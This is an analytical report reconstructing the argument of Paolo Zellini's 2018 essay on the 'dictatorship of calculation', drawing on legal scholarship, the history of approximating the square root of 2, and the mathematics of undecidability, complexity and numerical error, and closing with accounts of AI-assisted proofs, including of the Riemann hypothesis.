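# Paolo Zellini's "La dittatura del calcolo" (2018): its argument and how far its claims hold

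## Zellini, the book and its thesis

*La dittatura del calcolo* ("The dictatorship of calculation") is an essay by the Italian mathematician Paolo Zellini, which the Milan publisher Adelphi brought out in 2018. The title suggests the thesis that calculation by algorithm has become a form of power over society, the economy and thought. Zellini writes as a practitioner, having taught numerical analysis, the study of how to calculate well, for much of his career.

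No publisher's description, extract, review, chapter list or translation of the book was found, so its length and structure remain unknown. This report reconstructs the book's argument from its title, one legal scholar's use of that title, and Zellini's other writings. Parts of the reconstruction rest on very little evidence.

### Career and works

Zellini was born in Trieste in 1946, graduated in mathematics from the University of Rome and later taught numerical analysis at the city's Tor Vergata university, according to the author's note in laFeltrinelli's listing of *The Mathematics of the Gods and the Algorithms of Men*. His essays trace the history of mathematical thought through the ideas of infinity and number, and extend well beyond the West. He acknowledges Elémire Zolla, an Italian writer on mysticism and religious traditions, as an inspiration for this wider scope.

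Most of his books are essays for patient general readers. Adelphi published *Gnomon*, an inquiry into number, in 1999 and *Numero e logos* in 2010. *Complessità e iterazione numerica* (2013), which he wrote with Daniele Bertaccini and Carmine Di Fiore, is instead about matrices and fast algorithms. It shows that Zellini has worked on the efficiency of algorithms as a technical problem as well as a philosophical one. Abroad he is best known for *A Brief History of Infinity*. Abbey's, an Australian bookseller, quotes Italo Calvino as ranking it among the most important books of "the twentieth or twenty-first centuries". Calvino died in 1985, so the wording can hardly be his, and blurbs about Zellini deserve some caution.

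The best guide to his thinking just before 2018 is *La matematica degli dèi e gli algoritmi degli uomini*, the Italian original of the book that laFeltrinelli lists. It came out on 27 October 2016 and has 258 pages. The synopsis on ilLibraio.it, an Italian book site, opens with the old question of whether people invent numbers or discover something already in the world, then turns to how a thing can grow in size and yet remain the same. Penguin's blurb for the English translation presents mathematics as both a foundation for the reality it describes and a way of putting that reality in order. The book begins with Greek paradoxes and Indian altars and ends with what the blurb calls "our own contemporary obsession with algorithms".

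The Times Higher Education reviewer of the translation thought that many mathematical readers would be most interested in the later pages, on the implications of computational mathematics. Michael Barany, a historian of mathematics who reviewed the book for The Spectator in March 2020, was less enthusiastic. He found the exposition wandering and short on context, and thought that Zellini had made a case for a guide to the kinds of existence numbers can have but had not quite written one.

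A reader on ilLibraio.it picked out one sentence from that book as typical of its second half. Its gist is that a number exists only if an algorithm can construct it and that algorithm is efficient. The decimals of the square root of 2, for example, never end, so nobody can write them all out, but a procedure can produce as many as anyone wants. On the view in that sentence, the procedure must also produce them with a reasonable amount of work. By 2016, then, Zellini saw efficiency as part of what makes a mathematical object real, though this was a claim about numbers and not yet about power over people.

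The 2018 essay came next. His later books include *Il teorema di Pitagora* ("Pythagoras' theorem", 2023). The online cultural magazine Doppiozero has also reviewed a book of his on the continuum, the idea of unbroken quantity. In the book, Zellini takes up a programme of work that the philosopher Simone Weil had sketched. The review covers thinkers from Aristotle, who tied continuity to succession in time, to the nineteenth-century mathematicians who separated it entirely from time.

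The work that does name *La dittatura del calcolo* is a piece of legal theory, Giabardo's (2020) *Il giudice e l'algoritmo (in difesa dell'umanità del giudicare)* ("The judge and the algorithm, in defence of the humanity of judging"). Giabardo observes that "calculability" has become the key word of present-day law. He writes that jurists use it with such emphasis that one can foresee a dictatorship of calculation in the legal world too. He credits the phrase to Zellini, calls the book fine, and gives its place and year of publication (Milan, 2018) in a footnote, but he doesn't discuss its contents.

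Zellini's essay is easy to confuse with the similarly titled *La dittatura degli algoritmi* (2024) by Paolo Landi, who works in communication. newitalianbooks, a site that presents Italian titles to foreign publishers, summarises Landi's subject as an invisible technological dictatorship that transforms work and social groups under the "fake democracy of the Internet". Landi's argument is not evidence for Zellini's.

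### Algorithm, calculation, numerical analysis

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns given data into a result without further judgement. The word comes from the name of the Persian mathematician al-Khwarizmi. Apogeo's popular book *Algoritmi per la nostra vita* ("Algorithms for our life") points out that people followed algorithms long before machines did. It also concedes that the word now makes many people think of huge organisations handling huge amounts of data in inscrutable ways. Long division and a bank's lending system are both algorithms, but people worry only about the lending system. An argument about the power of algorithms can switch between the two senses without anyone noticing.

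The *calcolo* of Zellini's title means calculation, or carrying out algorithms on numbers, by hand or by machine. The Italian word also covers what English speakers call calculus. This probably explains the odd phrase "Mesopotamian calculus" in the English blurb of the 2016 book, where "calculus" must mean reckoning.

Numerical analysis is the study of algorithms that find approximate numerical answers, and of their errors and the work they require. For example, three friends want to split a restaurant bill of 100 euros equally. Long division is the algorithm, and applying it to 100 and 3 is the calculation. It gives 33, remainder 1, then a 3 after the decimal point, remainder 1, then another 3, and so on for ever. The friends stop at 33.33 each and are one cent short. A numerical analyst would ask how large the error is at any stopping point and how much work it takes to shrink it. Here,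 after *n* decimal places each share is too small by 1/(3 × 10ⁿ) euros, and every further decimal takes one more step and cuts the error to a tenth of its previous size.

Suppose one of the friends drank only water. Long division can't determine whether an equal split is fair, so somebody has to decide that before the division starts. If nobody raises the question because 33.33 looks like the answer, calculation has in a small way replaced judgement. A "dictatorship of calculation" would have to mean something like this on a much larger scale if the phrase is to be more than a complaint about computers.

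### The thesis as a chain of claims

The thesis is that algorithms now settle matters that people once settled by judgement, and that people accept the results because algorithms are efficient and seem objective. On this view, that acceptance gives calculation authority over society, the economy and thought, but those who rely on calculation overlook its limits. No source on the 2018 book confirms that Zellini makes any of these claims. Giabardo's article confirms only the phrase in the title, and Zellini's other works support some of the claims better than others.

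The argument is weakest at its first step, the claim that algorithms have displaced human judgement. This claim does not appear in the descriptions of Zellini's other books. The phrase "obsession with algorithms" is a publisher's, and it describes an attitude. Giabardo does make the claim about courts, but carefully. In 2020 he thought that talk of a robot judge was premature at best and perhaps legal science fiction. His concern was the ideal behind the technology, which is to narrow the judge's discretion until none is left. He borrowed Zellini's phrase to describe a trend, not a completed change. Whether automated decisions have since displaced human judgement is an empirical question that a book's title cannot settle.

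The algorithm's authority supposedly rests on efficiency and objectivity, which are quite different. Efficiency is measurable, and Zellini has written about it both as a technician and as a philosopher. Objectivity is harder to define. Giabardo (2023), in *Ancora su "Il giudice e l'algoritmo"* ("More on the judge and the algorithm"), describes a view of the judge as an airline pilot, who does best to follow the instruments because they are more precise and reliable than any human being. On this view, the machine's answer is more objective and predictable, and the judge needs very good reasons to depart from it. Giabardo objects that a forecast drawn from thousands of past rulings gives the decision of the average judge, which is consistent with what other judges have done but may still be wrong for the people in the case. This is a good objection to algorithms that generalise from past decisions,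 but it does not apply to a correctly programmed tax table.

Giabardo's article also contains the slogan that to calculate is not to think, which a reader could easily mistake for Zellini's. Giabardo credits it to the French jurist Alain Supiot and calls it Heideggerian in spirit.

There is more evidence for the claim that calculation has authority over society, the economy and thought, if one accepts evidence from the neighbouring books. Barany wrote, in a review quoted in Abbey's review, that Zellini treats the power of numbers to "make realities" as a defining feature of the modern condition, with a history that goes back to antiquity. This comes close to a social thesis. Credit scores are an example of this power, though not one Barany gives. When a lender refuses a loan because the applicant's score is low, the applicant's prospects get worse.

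The closest statement on thought concerns Zellini's 2023 book, *Il teorema di Pitagora*. According to the description in Libreria Coletti's listing, modern calculation has carefully removed the religious and philosophical motives that marked its origin. As a result, it has lost a wider sphere of exactness and the ideal world that the mathematician Hermann Weyl placed at the heart of that exactness. If this is a fair account of Zellini's view, he thinks calculation has narrowed the idea of exactness. But the passage describes a loss within mathematics and philosophy, and it would be a stretch to read it as a statement about social control.

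The economy has the least support. The accounts of Zellini's other books don't deal with it. Giabardo mentions a series of studies by the jurist Natalino Irti, including one on capitalism and legal calculability. The connection makes sense, because people who trade and sign contracts want to know in advance what a court will do, but Giabardo does not attribute the subject to Zellini.

Giabardo foresees a dictatorship of calculation in the legal world *too* ("anche"), which suggests that he took Zellini's phrase to describe a condition that already held elsewhere. His own position is narrower. He is content for an engineer to be a perfect calculator and for a pharmacologist to be impassive, and he objects only when the same is demanded of a judge, who has to resolve a conflict between people. On this view, the authority of calculation is harmful only outside its proper field.

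The claim about limits is the one that can most securely be attributed to Zellini, at least in its first half. Barany reports that principles of algorithmic efficiency put hard limits on what can be calculated and how precisely, and that Zellini illustrates what these limits involve. Mathematicians know of further limits, such as questions that no algorithm can answer in every case and small errors that grow as a calculation proceeds. The second half, that users overlook these limits, is a claim about people, which no theorem can establish. An official who takes a program's output as final may overlook them, but an engineer who knows the program's error bounds does not. How common each kind of user is can only be learned by observation.

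### Who or what dictates

"Dictatorship" in the title could mean rule by the people who own the algorithms, by the machines that run them, or by calculation as a method. The grammar suggests the method, since *del calcolo* makes calculation the dictator and mentions neither owners nor machines. This is weak evidence, because titles exaggerate and publishers often help choose them.

Giabardo uses the phrase for a method. In his account, the wish for a mechanical judge is much older than the computer. He traces it to the belief that a civil code, with its numbered articles, could contain the whole of private law. He also cites the jurist Francesco Carnelutti, who worried in the late 1940s that ready-made summaries of earlier rulings spared judges the "fatigue of thinking". Judges gave up some of their judgement because a procedure could do the work for them, although no machine was involved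 and nobody in particular was giving orders.

The legal scholars Amedeo Santosuosso and Giovanni Sartor, quoted by Giabardo in 2023, argue that machines decide nothing because nobody has given them the authority to decide. Machines replace human beings only if human beings hand over their own tasks, whether by law or by passively following the output. Giabardo finds this reassuring up to a point, but he suspects that many judges would follow the machine to protect themselves, even where the result seemed unjust. If he is right, a dictatorship of calculation could exist without a dictator, provided enough people preferred not to answer for their decisions. The metaphor is then awkward, because these people could end the regime by exercising their own judgement, while the subjects of most dictatorships could not.

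I found no statement by Zellini about artificial intelligence since 2018, so I don't know whether his view has changed.

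## Evidence from history: calculation before computers

Zellini set out his history of calculation in his 2016 book, and it is unknown whether the 2018 essay retells it. The e-book service Perlego lists nineteen chapters in the English translation of the 2016 book, in very roughly chronological order. They begin with the "mathematics of the gods" and Greek puzzles about motion, go on to the nineteenth-century definitions of number, and end with the growth and efficiency of algorithms. The theologian Andrew Davison explained the book's title in his 2021 review of the translation for the Church Times. The mathematics of the gods consists of eternal truths that people can only discover, while the algorithms of men are what people can build in a finite number of moves, perhaps from an arbitrary starting point.

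### Altars and the square root of 2

The Shulba Sutras are Indian texts of the first millennium BC that contain rules for building altars. Tony Mann, who reviewed the translation for Times Higher Education, describes doubling the volume of an altar of a given shape as a major theme of the texts. If the height stays the same, a square altar with a side of 1 needs a new side whose square is 2. No fraction has a square of exactly 2, which according to legend perplexed the Pythagoreans. The builder therefore needs an approximation and a way to find it.

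One ancient method starts from any positive guess *x*. A rectangle with sides *x* and 2/*x* has an area of 2. If *x* is longer than the side of the square, 2/*x* is shorter, so the average of the two makes a better guess. Repeating the step from a first guess of 1 gives these values:

| Step | Value | In decimals | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 3/2 | 1.5 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 17/12 | 1.416667 | 0.0025 |
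| 3 | 577/408 | 1.41421569 | 0.0000021 |
| 4 | 665857/470832 | 1.41421356237469 | 0.0000000000016 |

The method is fast because each step roughly doubles the number of correct decimals. If a guess *x* differs from the true root by *e*, the next guess differs from it by *e*²/(2*x*), and squaring a small number makes it much smaller. For an altar with an original side of 10 metres, using 577/408 would make the new side too long by about a fiftieth of a millimetre.

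The Shulba Sutras contain this value, written as 1 + 1/3 + 1/(3×4) − 1/(3×4×34). The first three terms add up to 17/12, and the last subtracts 1/408. But the texts state the rule without deriving it, so the match does not prove that the value came from averaging. A Babylonian clay tablet from the early second millennium BC raises the same difficulty. It gives the square root of 2 in base 60 as 1 + 24/60 + 51/60² + 10/60³. Truncating 577/408 after three base-60 places produces these digits, but so does truncating the true root, so the scribe could have used any sufficiently accurate method. A clear description of the averaging rule survives in the work of Heron of Alexandria, from the first century AD.

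### Growth and what stays the same

Zellini is interested not only in the accuracy of such procedures but also in how a thing can grow and stay the same. Ute Körner Literary Agent's *The Mathematics of the Gods and the Algorithms of Humans*, a short summary for foreign publishers, compares this question with the physicists' question of what matter consists of. In the geometrical version, a figure grows but keeps its shape when a piece the Greeks called a gnomon is added to it. Zellini devotes a chapter to the gnomon.

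For a square of side *s*, the gnomon is an L-shaped border of width *h*. It consists of two strips, each of area *sh*, and a corner of area *h*², so the enlarged square has an area of *s*² + 2*sh* + *h*². If the target area is 2, ignoring the corner gives *h* = (2 − *s*²)/(2*s*). Adding this *h* to *s* gives the average of *s* and 2/*s*, which is the rule in the table. When *s* is 17/12, *h* is −1/408, the last term of the Indian formula. The new square's area exceeds 2 by *h*², the area of the ignored corner, which shrinks much faster than the strips.

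Differential calculus also depends on discarding that corner. Mann reports that Zellini connects the altar problem to calculus through the rate at which a volume grows as its side changes. The reviews don't reproduce Zellini's working, so the derivation above only illustrates the connection.

In this example, the rule stays the same while the numbers change at every step. The square root of 2 is the only positive number the rule leaves unchanged, since the average of √2 and 2/√2 is √2. Barany (2020), in *Let's leave philosophers to puzzle over the reality of numbers*, sees a question about stability as the link between the two halves of Zellini's book. As numbers grow through sacred calculations, and later through secular ones, thinkers ask what remains stable enough to count as real. Zellini's answer is calculability, so on his view the averaging rule is part of what makes the square root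 of 2 real.

### From myth to the definition of number

Zellini had already written at length about the religious side of the subject in *Numero e logos* (2010), translated into Spanish as *Número y «logos»* (Zellini, 2018). There he retells an episode from the *Odyssey* in which Menelaus, stranded near Egypt, hides with three companions under sealskins among the herd of the sea god Proteus. Proteus counts his seals in fives, includes the men by mistake and lies down to sleep. The men seize him, and he tells Menelaus how to get home. Zellini suggests that the intruders in the count are an early mythical image of the irrational number, which is outside the proper order of numbers but still reveals a truth. He writes that science would manage to represent such numbers only indirectly, by formal definitions or approximation procedures.

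This is an interpretation of a poem, and Zellini himself asks whether Homer can legitimately be credited with allegory, since deliberate allegory seems to date from the sixth century BC at the earliest. His point about language is firmer. The Greek verb *legein*, the source of *logos* (reason, speech or ratio), often means gathering and counting in Homer. That supports a link between counting and early ideas of reason, though it is little evidence of how any Greek calculated. The same book has a chapter called "Numerical calculation and the power of science", so Zellini had already put calculation and power together eight years before *La dittatura del calcolo*. However, the chapter title refers to the power of science and does not mention society.

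The formal definitions came in the nineteenth century. Georg Cantor defined irrational numbers by "fundamental sequences", endless lists of fractions whose terms eventually stay as close to one another as anyone demands. The values in the table are the start of such a list, and for Cantor the list itself could define the square root of 2. Richard Dedekind instead defined the number by a division of all fractions into two classes, in this case the positive ones whose square is greater than 2 and all the others. (The English chapter title has "Dedekind's Sections" where mathematicians say "cuts". Mann noticed that the translators occasionally got mathematical terms wrong.) Both definitions are exact, but neither requires a workable rule for producing the list or sorting the fractions, and that rule is what Zellini cares about.

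Around 1900 contradictions appeared in the theory of sets on which this work relied. In the best known, Bertrand Russell's, the set of all sets that do not contain themselves contains itself if and only if it doesn't. Some mathematicians looked for safety in proofs that a person could check in finitely many steps, which raised the question of what exactly a step-by-step procedure is. Alan Turing gave an answer in 1936. Barany credits Zellini with connecting the older debate about what numbers are to this later theory of computing. A chapter near the end of the book has both "reality" and "efficiency" in its title, and the next, "Verum et Factum", recalls the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico, who held that people truly know only what they have made.

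Mann asks whether it matters how long an algorithm takes, and whether a thing is a number at all if even an approximate value would take longer than the age of the universe to calculate. The square root of 2 passes any such test easily, but how easily depends on the method. Repeatedly halving an interval that contains the root takes more than three million steps to fix a million decimals. Averaging takes 21, although the later steps involve very long numbers. The number is the same in both cases, and it would be odd to call it more real because somebody found a faster method. Zellini could reply that only the best possible algorithm counts, whether or not anyone has found it. But then a number's reality would depend on a fact that might not have been discovered yet, which brings back some of the mathematics of the gods.

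Mann also objects that Zellini concentrates on the calculations of applied mathematical modelling, and that large parts of modern mathematics lie outside them. For instance, specialists regard the Monster group, a vast but finite algebraic structure, as real, and that status doesn't depend on an approximation procedure. Calculability may therefore be a good account of the numbers engineers use without being an account of mathematical existence in general.

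### The historical argument and Barany's objections

The historical argument for a dictatorship of calculation would run roughly as follows. Calculation once served purposes outside itself, such as building a correct altar or understanding what is permanent in nature. Modern calculation dropped those purposes, according to the description of Zellini's 2023 book on Pythagoras, but kept its prestige. If so, the present authority of algorithms is a historical development that people could change. No source attributes this argument as a whole to the 2018 book.

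The altar example supports the beginning of Zellini's argument better than its conclusion. A builder who used 577/408 followed a rule as mechanically as any computer does. But the rite determined what to build, and the arithmetic determined only the length of the side. The example does not explain how calculation could later acquire authority over the choice of goals.

Zellini argues that, in the philosophically important cases, numbers gave reality to the things they counted. This reverses the usual assumption that two apples come before the number two. Barany's main objection is that Zellini reaches this conclusion by setting aside most of the counting that people have done and reading philosophical texts about divine and natural existence. Numbers were always likely to look like a source of reality in those texts. A storekeeper's tally of grain jars might leave a different impression.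 The opening of *Numero e logos* fits Barany's description, since it draws mostly on poets and philosophers such as Homer, Hesiod, Plato and Porphyry.

Barany also writes that many of the historical assertions in the 2016 book, taken at face value, are "simply incorrect", and that Zellini ignores nearly all the recent scholarship on the cultural history of numbers and algorithms. Barany gives no example of an error, so the charge of inaccuracy is hard to assess. The complaint about selection is more damaging, because a history can be accurate in every detail and still be unrepresentative.

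Barany does see a use for Zellini's reversal, though the application is his own. He argues that data record only a tiny part of human experience, and that algorithms turn them into predictions and actions that override the experience they are supposed to represent. Zellini comes near this subject at the end of the 2016 book, where he mentions populations, economics and nuclear fission. Davison complains that the book has no conclusion and "simply stops dead". The bookseller Abbey's quotes Barany as saying that the book concerns "the philosophy, history and mathematics" but leaves out the rest of the phrase, "of old and dead white men", so readers who know his review only from Abbey's will get a kinder impression of it than he intended.

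### Pasquinelli's rival history

Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher of science in Venice, also begins with ritual but reaches a different explanation in *The Eye of the Master* (2023), a social history of artificial intelligence. Reviewing the Italian edition in *A proposito di Matteo Pasquinelli, Nell’occhio dell’algoritmo*, Consolati (2026) describes the book's opening as a history of the algorithm before the algorithm, running from ancient rituals through early calculation to the discipline of colonial plantations. For Pasquinelli, an algorithm is a social script. People who work together develop rules that others can write down and repeat, and the mathematics imitates the order already present in their cooperation.

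Charles Babbage's calculating engines, designed in nineteenth-century England, are his main industrial example. Bonini (2024), in *L'occhio del padrone*, explains how calculation was organised before them. Merchant ships depended on tables of logarithms to find their longitude. Mathematicians formulated the problems, "algebraists" broke them down into simple operations, and low-status workers called computers did the sums by hand. Babbage wanted steam-powered machines to do this last task. According to Pasquinelli's "labour theory of automation", the machine copied an existing division of labour, and managers could mechanise the work because they had already divided and measured it.

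Babbage's case does not clearly favour Pasquinelli's explanation over one based on efficiency. Bonini says that errors in the tables caused shipwrecks and the loss of valuable cargoes, which is reason enough to want a more reliable method. He also says that Babbage meant to monitor the workers and then replace them with less recalcitrant machines. Both motives led to the same engine, so better evidence would come from cases where they would lead to different choices. If employers adopted a system that measured workers closely but calculated no better or more cheaply than the old one, Pasquinelli's explanation would gain support. If people adopted a faster procedure where nobody had workers to control, as a mathematician does when choosing the averaging rule over halving, efficiency would be the simpler explanation.

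The two histories also differ in mood. The one reconstructed from Zellini's works is about a loss, while Consolati praises Pasquinelli for neither lamenting irreversible losses nor treating the owners of technology companies as nearly all-powerful. In Pasquinelli's account, the important question is who commands the cooperation that algorithms organise, and a return to the religious or philosophical origins of calculation would not answer it.

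Neither Consolati nor Bonini mentions Zellini, and it remains unclear whether Pasquinelli cites him. If Pasquinelli relied on Zellini for the ancient material, the agreement between their two books about ritual would be weaker evidence, because the books would not be independent sources.

History can show that people followed exact procedures thousands of years before computers, and for very different purposes, so the present use of algorithms is not the only possible one. It cannot show how much authority algorithms have now, because evidence about altars and theorems gives no information about courts or banks. The two accounts both start from ritual but explain modern algorithms differently, so a shared origin does not identify a cause.

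A long history can even weaken Zellini's case. Consolati notices a tension between Pasquinelli's claim that capitalism changed the nature of calculation and his claim that it extended an abstraction of labour already present in antiquity. Zellini faces a similar problem. If numbers have been making realities since the Vedic altars, he needs to show what sets the "dictatorship" of 2018 apart from earlier periods. Consolati also doubts that automatic rules have ever been enough to hold a society together. He points to the open force that accompanied the rise of capitalism, which would be missing from an account of power that considers only procedures.

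## Evidence from mathematics: what calculation cannot do

Three kinds of limit on calculation matter here. A class of questions is undecidable if no single algorithm can answer them all. Computational complexity is how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Numerical error is the difference between the answer a machine computes and the true one.

No source shows that the 2018 book uses any of them. Barany's review of the 2016 book points to complexity and numerical error, but it doesn't show that undecidable questions are part of Zellini's argument.

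### Undecidability

Fabris (2020), in the lecture notes *Complessità e Crittografia*, places the foundations of the theory of what algorithms can do before the first digital computer, which Konrad Zuse built in Germany between 1936 and 1938. Some logicians of the time hoped to mechanise mathematics, so that every theorem would follow from a few axioms by fixed rules. In 1936 Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every statement, whether such a derivation exists. His paper dealt with machines that print endless strings of digits, but textbooks now usually present the central idea as the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. Running the program settles the matter only if it stops, since a program that is still running after a year may stop later.

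Suppose somebody has written a program, H, that always answers this question correctly. H reads the text of any program, together with an input, and after a finite time prints either "stops" or "runs for ever". It is then easy to write a second program, D, that reads the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop, and if H prints "runs for ever", D stops.

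Now suppose D is given its own text as input. If D stops, H must have printed "runs for ever", and if D runs for ever, H must have printed "stops". H's answer is wrong in both cases, but we assumed that H is always right, so H cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it leaves open how much people can find out about a particular program. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is an example. Riemann connected the primes to the points where the zeta function equals zero. As Zaccagnini explains in *L'IA dimostra la Congettura di Riemann*, infinitely many of these points lie in a strip, symmetrically about its centre line. The hypothesis is that all of them lie on that line.

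In 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias published an equivalent statement that needs only elementary mathematics. Let σ(*n*) be the sum of the divisors of *n*, and let *H*ₙ be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if, for every whole number *n* from 1 upwards,

σ(*n*) ≤ *H*ₙ + exp(*H*ₙ) × ln(*H*ₙ).

For *n* = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.32. A short program can test 2, 3, 4 and so on, and stop at the first number for which the rule fails. It runs for ever exactly when the hypothesis is true. Nobody could have confirmed that it runs for ever by watching it, but a proof settled the question in November 2026.

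Undecidability is a rather remote limit for everyday computers, because the theorem assumes unlimited memory. A computer with a fixed memory and no further input has finitely many possible states, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat the same steps forever. In principle, an observer could wait to see which happens, but even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so this method would take far too long.

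### Complexity

Suppose one algorithm takes *n*³ steps on a problem of size *n* and another takes 2ⁿ. At *n* = 50, the first takes 125,000 steps and the second about 1.13 × 10¹⁵. A machine that does a billion steps a second finishes the first in an eighth of a millisecond and the second in 13 days. At *n* = 100, the times are a millisecond and about 40 trillion years. Better hardware hardly helps the second algorithm. In the same time, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle problems ten times as large with the first algorithm, but only about ten units larger with the second.

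The class P contains the problems with reasonably fast algorithms, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, whether or not they are quick to find. Whether the two classes are the same was still an open question on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. The column's example is splitting a large number into its prime factors. Multiplying the factors is a quick way to check the answer, but finding them seems to be hard. Online encryption depends on that difficulty, so a limit on calculation can also protect people.

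Most researchers think that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm. The theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gave this a probability of 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. He had lowered his figure from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that the work needed to solve a standard family of logic puzzles must grow exponentially. The refutation is a reason not to say that hard problems are known to need 2ⁿ steps. Many functions grow faster than *n*³ but more slowly than 2ⁿ. For example, 2 to the power √*n* eventually overtakes every fixed power of *n*, but at *n* = 100 it is only 1,024.

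His confidence went back up by a point because of two AI-generated proofs that the companies released on 23 November 2026. They settle VP versus VNP, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, and concern two quantities with nearly identical formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 50 rows and 50 columns, each is a sum of about 3 × 10⁶⁴ products. Elimination finds the determinant without writing these out, in about 42,000 multiplications. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because any scheme of additions and multiplications that computes it for a table with *n* rows and *n* columns needs a number of operations that eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*.

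Without such a proof, there may be a shortcut that nobody has found. Aaronson also mentions a problem about connecting the points of a network at the lowest total cost. Researchers had spent decades looking for an algorithm that solved it as fast as the theory allowed. Three computer scientists posted one that same day and credited AI with the main ideas. A claim that calculation can't do something efficiently therefore needs either a proof or a date as of which no efficient method was known.

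It's also unclear how far complexity restrains the use of algorithms in society. The theorems are mostly about exact answers in the worst cases, but a delivery company will accept a route 1% longer than the shortest one. Many calculations that matter a lot to the people concerned, such as adding up a credit score, take very few steps.

### Numerical error

Numerical error is the limit closest to Zellini's own field, and two equations are enough to show it:

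*x* + *y* = 2
*x* + 1.0001*y* = 2.0001

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 0.0001*y* = 0.0001, so *y* = 1 and *x* = 1. If the last number changes from 2.0001 to 2.0002, the subtraction gives 0.0001*y* = 0.0002, so *y* = 2 and *x* = 0. A change of one part in 20,000 has doubled *y* and reduced *x* from 1 to 0. On a graph, the equations are two almost parallel lines, so a tiny shift in either moves their crossing point a long way.

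The condition number measures this sensitivity. It is the largest factor by which a small relative error in the data can grow on its way to the solution. For a system with a table of coefficients *A*, one common version is

κ(*A*) = ‖*A*‖ × ‖*A*⁻¹‖,

where *A*⁻¹ is the inverse table, which turns the right-hand sides into the solution, and ‖*A*‖ is the largest row total, ignoring minus signs. Here the row totals give 2.0001 for *A* and 20,001 for its inverse, so the condition number is about 40,000. The change above produced only half of the possible magnification. Lowering the first right-hand side to 1.9999 at the same time produces all of it, and the solution moves to *x* = −1.0001, *y* = 3.

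The computer causes none of this, since a perfect calculator would give the same answers. Rounding adds further error. A machine that kept only four digits would store 1.0001 as 1.000, and the two equations would become the same equation, with infinitely many solutions. Real machines usually keep about sixteen digits. A condition number of 40,000 means losing between four and five of them, which leaves plenty if the data are exact. If the data are measurements good to four digits, the machine will still print sixteen digits, but the solution may have no correct ones.

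In the 1940s mathematicians feared that rounding errors would make large systems unmanageable. Harold Hotelling, an American statistician, estimated in 1943 that elimination might magnify rounding errors by a factor of 4 for each additional equation. For 50 equations that would mean carrying about thirty extra digits. John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine, in *Numerical Inverting of Matrices of High Order* (1947), proved a much smaller bound for an important class of systems. In modern terms, the error grows at most in proportion to *n*² times the condition number. They converted other systems to this class, which made the condition number larger. In *Rounding-off Errors in Matrix Processes* (1948), which introduced the term "condition number", Turing similarly concluded that the errors in the methods he examined were normally moderate and did not have to build up exponentially.

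So the founding papers on rounding error were largely encouraging about calculation. They gave people grounds for trusting machines with large systems, provided that somebody took account of the condition number. An essay on the limits of calculation could cite them fairly only if it mentioned both the grounds for trust and the caveat.

This is probably the easiest of the three limits for users to overlook. A researcher may want to separate the effects of two things that nearly always occur together, such as parents' income and the quality of the local school. The resulting equations are nearly parallel, so slightly different data can turn a large effect into none. The printed answer looks equally precise in both cases. The averaging rule for the square root of 2 is less sensitive to errors, because each step corrects those of the one before.

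### From theorems to machines

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe, a mathematician and AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, draw a much larger conclusion from mathematics, that machines cannot match human intelligence. Smith outlined the case to Il Sole 24 Ore in an interview by Soldavini (2024), *L’intelligenza artificiale non dominerà il mondo*. He argues that every AI program is an algorithm that turns strings of 0s and 1s into other strings. An algorithm could reproduce human intelligence only with a mathematical model of the human nervous system, human languages and societies. Smith holds that no such model is possible, because these are complex systems made of further complex systems, and that artificial general intelligence therefore cannot be achieved. In his view, quantum computers would not help, because they would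 only calculate faster what Turing's machines can already calculate.

Smith accepts that machines do well at narrower tasks, such as chess and medical diagnosis. He thinks they could even set penalties for driving offences, but could never replace a police officer directing traffic or a doctor on a hospital round. He concludes that the idea of algorithms ruling people makes no sense.

Zellini's title suggests the reverse, yet both positions could be right. A tool has authority if people follow its output, whether or not it is intelligent. The judges whom Giabardo imagines following a machine to protect themselves would be no freer if the machine were unintelligent. Even a complete proof of Landgrebe and Smith's thesis would therefore not rule out a dictatorship of calculation.

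Theorems about undecidability, complexity and rounding don't distinguish people from machines. Nobody has a method that solves the halting problem, and a method that a person could write down as exact steps would be an algorithm, which Turing's proof excludes. A clerk with a pencil needs as many steps as a computer for the same procedure, and usually rounds more. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that people do differ from machines, because a mathematician can see the truth of certain statements that a given consistent system of rules cannot prove. But the mathematician must first know that the system is consistent, and it is doubtful that anybody could know this about a system complicated enough to imitate a human mathematician.

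Landgrebe and Smith's main premise instead concerns the modelling of complex systems. I find it plausible that nobody can write down an accurate mathematical model of a brain or a society, but I doubt it follows that no machine can do what a brain does. Programmers built chess programs that beat every human player without modelling a chess player's brain. Smith could answer that chess has fixed rules and conversation doesn't. That would make language the better test, and chatbots converse fluently although nobody gave them a complete mathematical theory of language.

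### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that few had expected a proof so soon. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

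The check took about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, not an easier one. Several separate programs then checked the proof itself. Two of these programs have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

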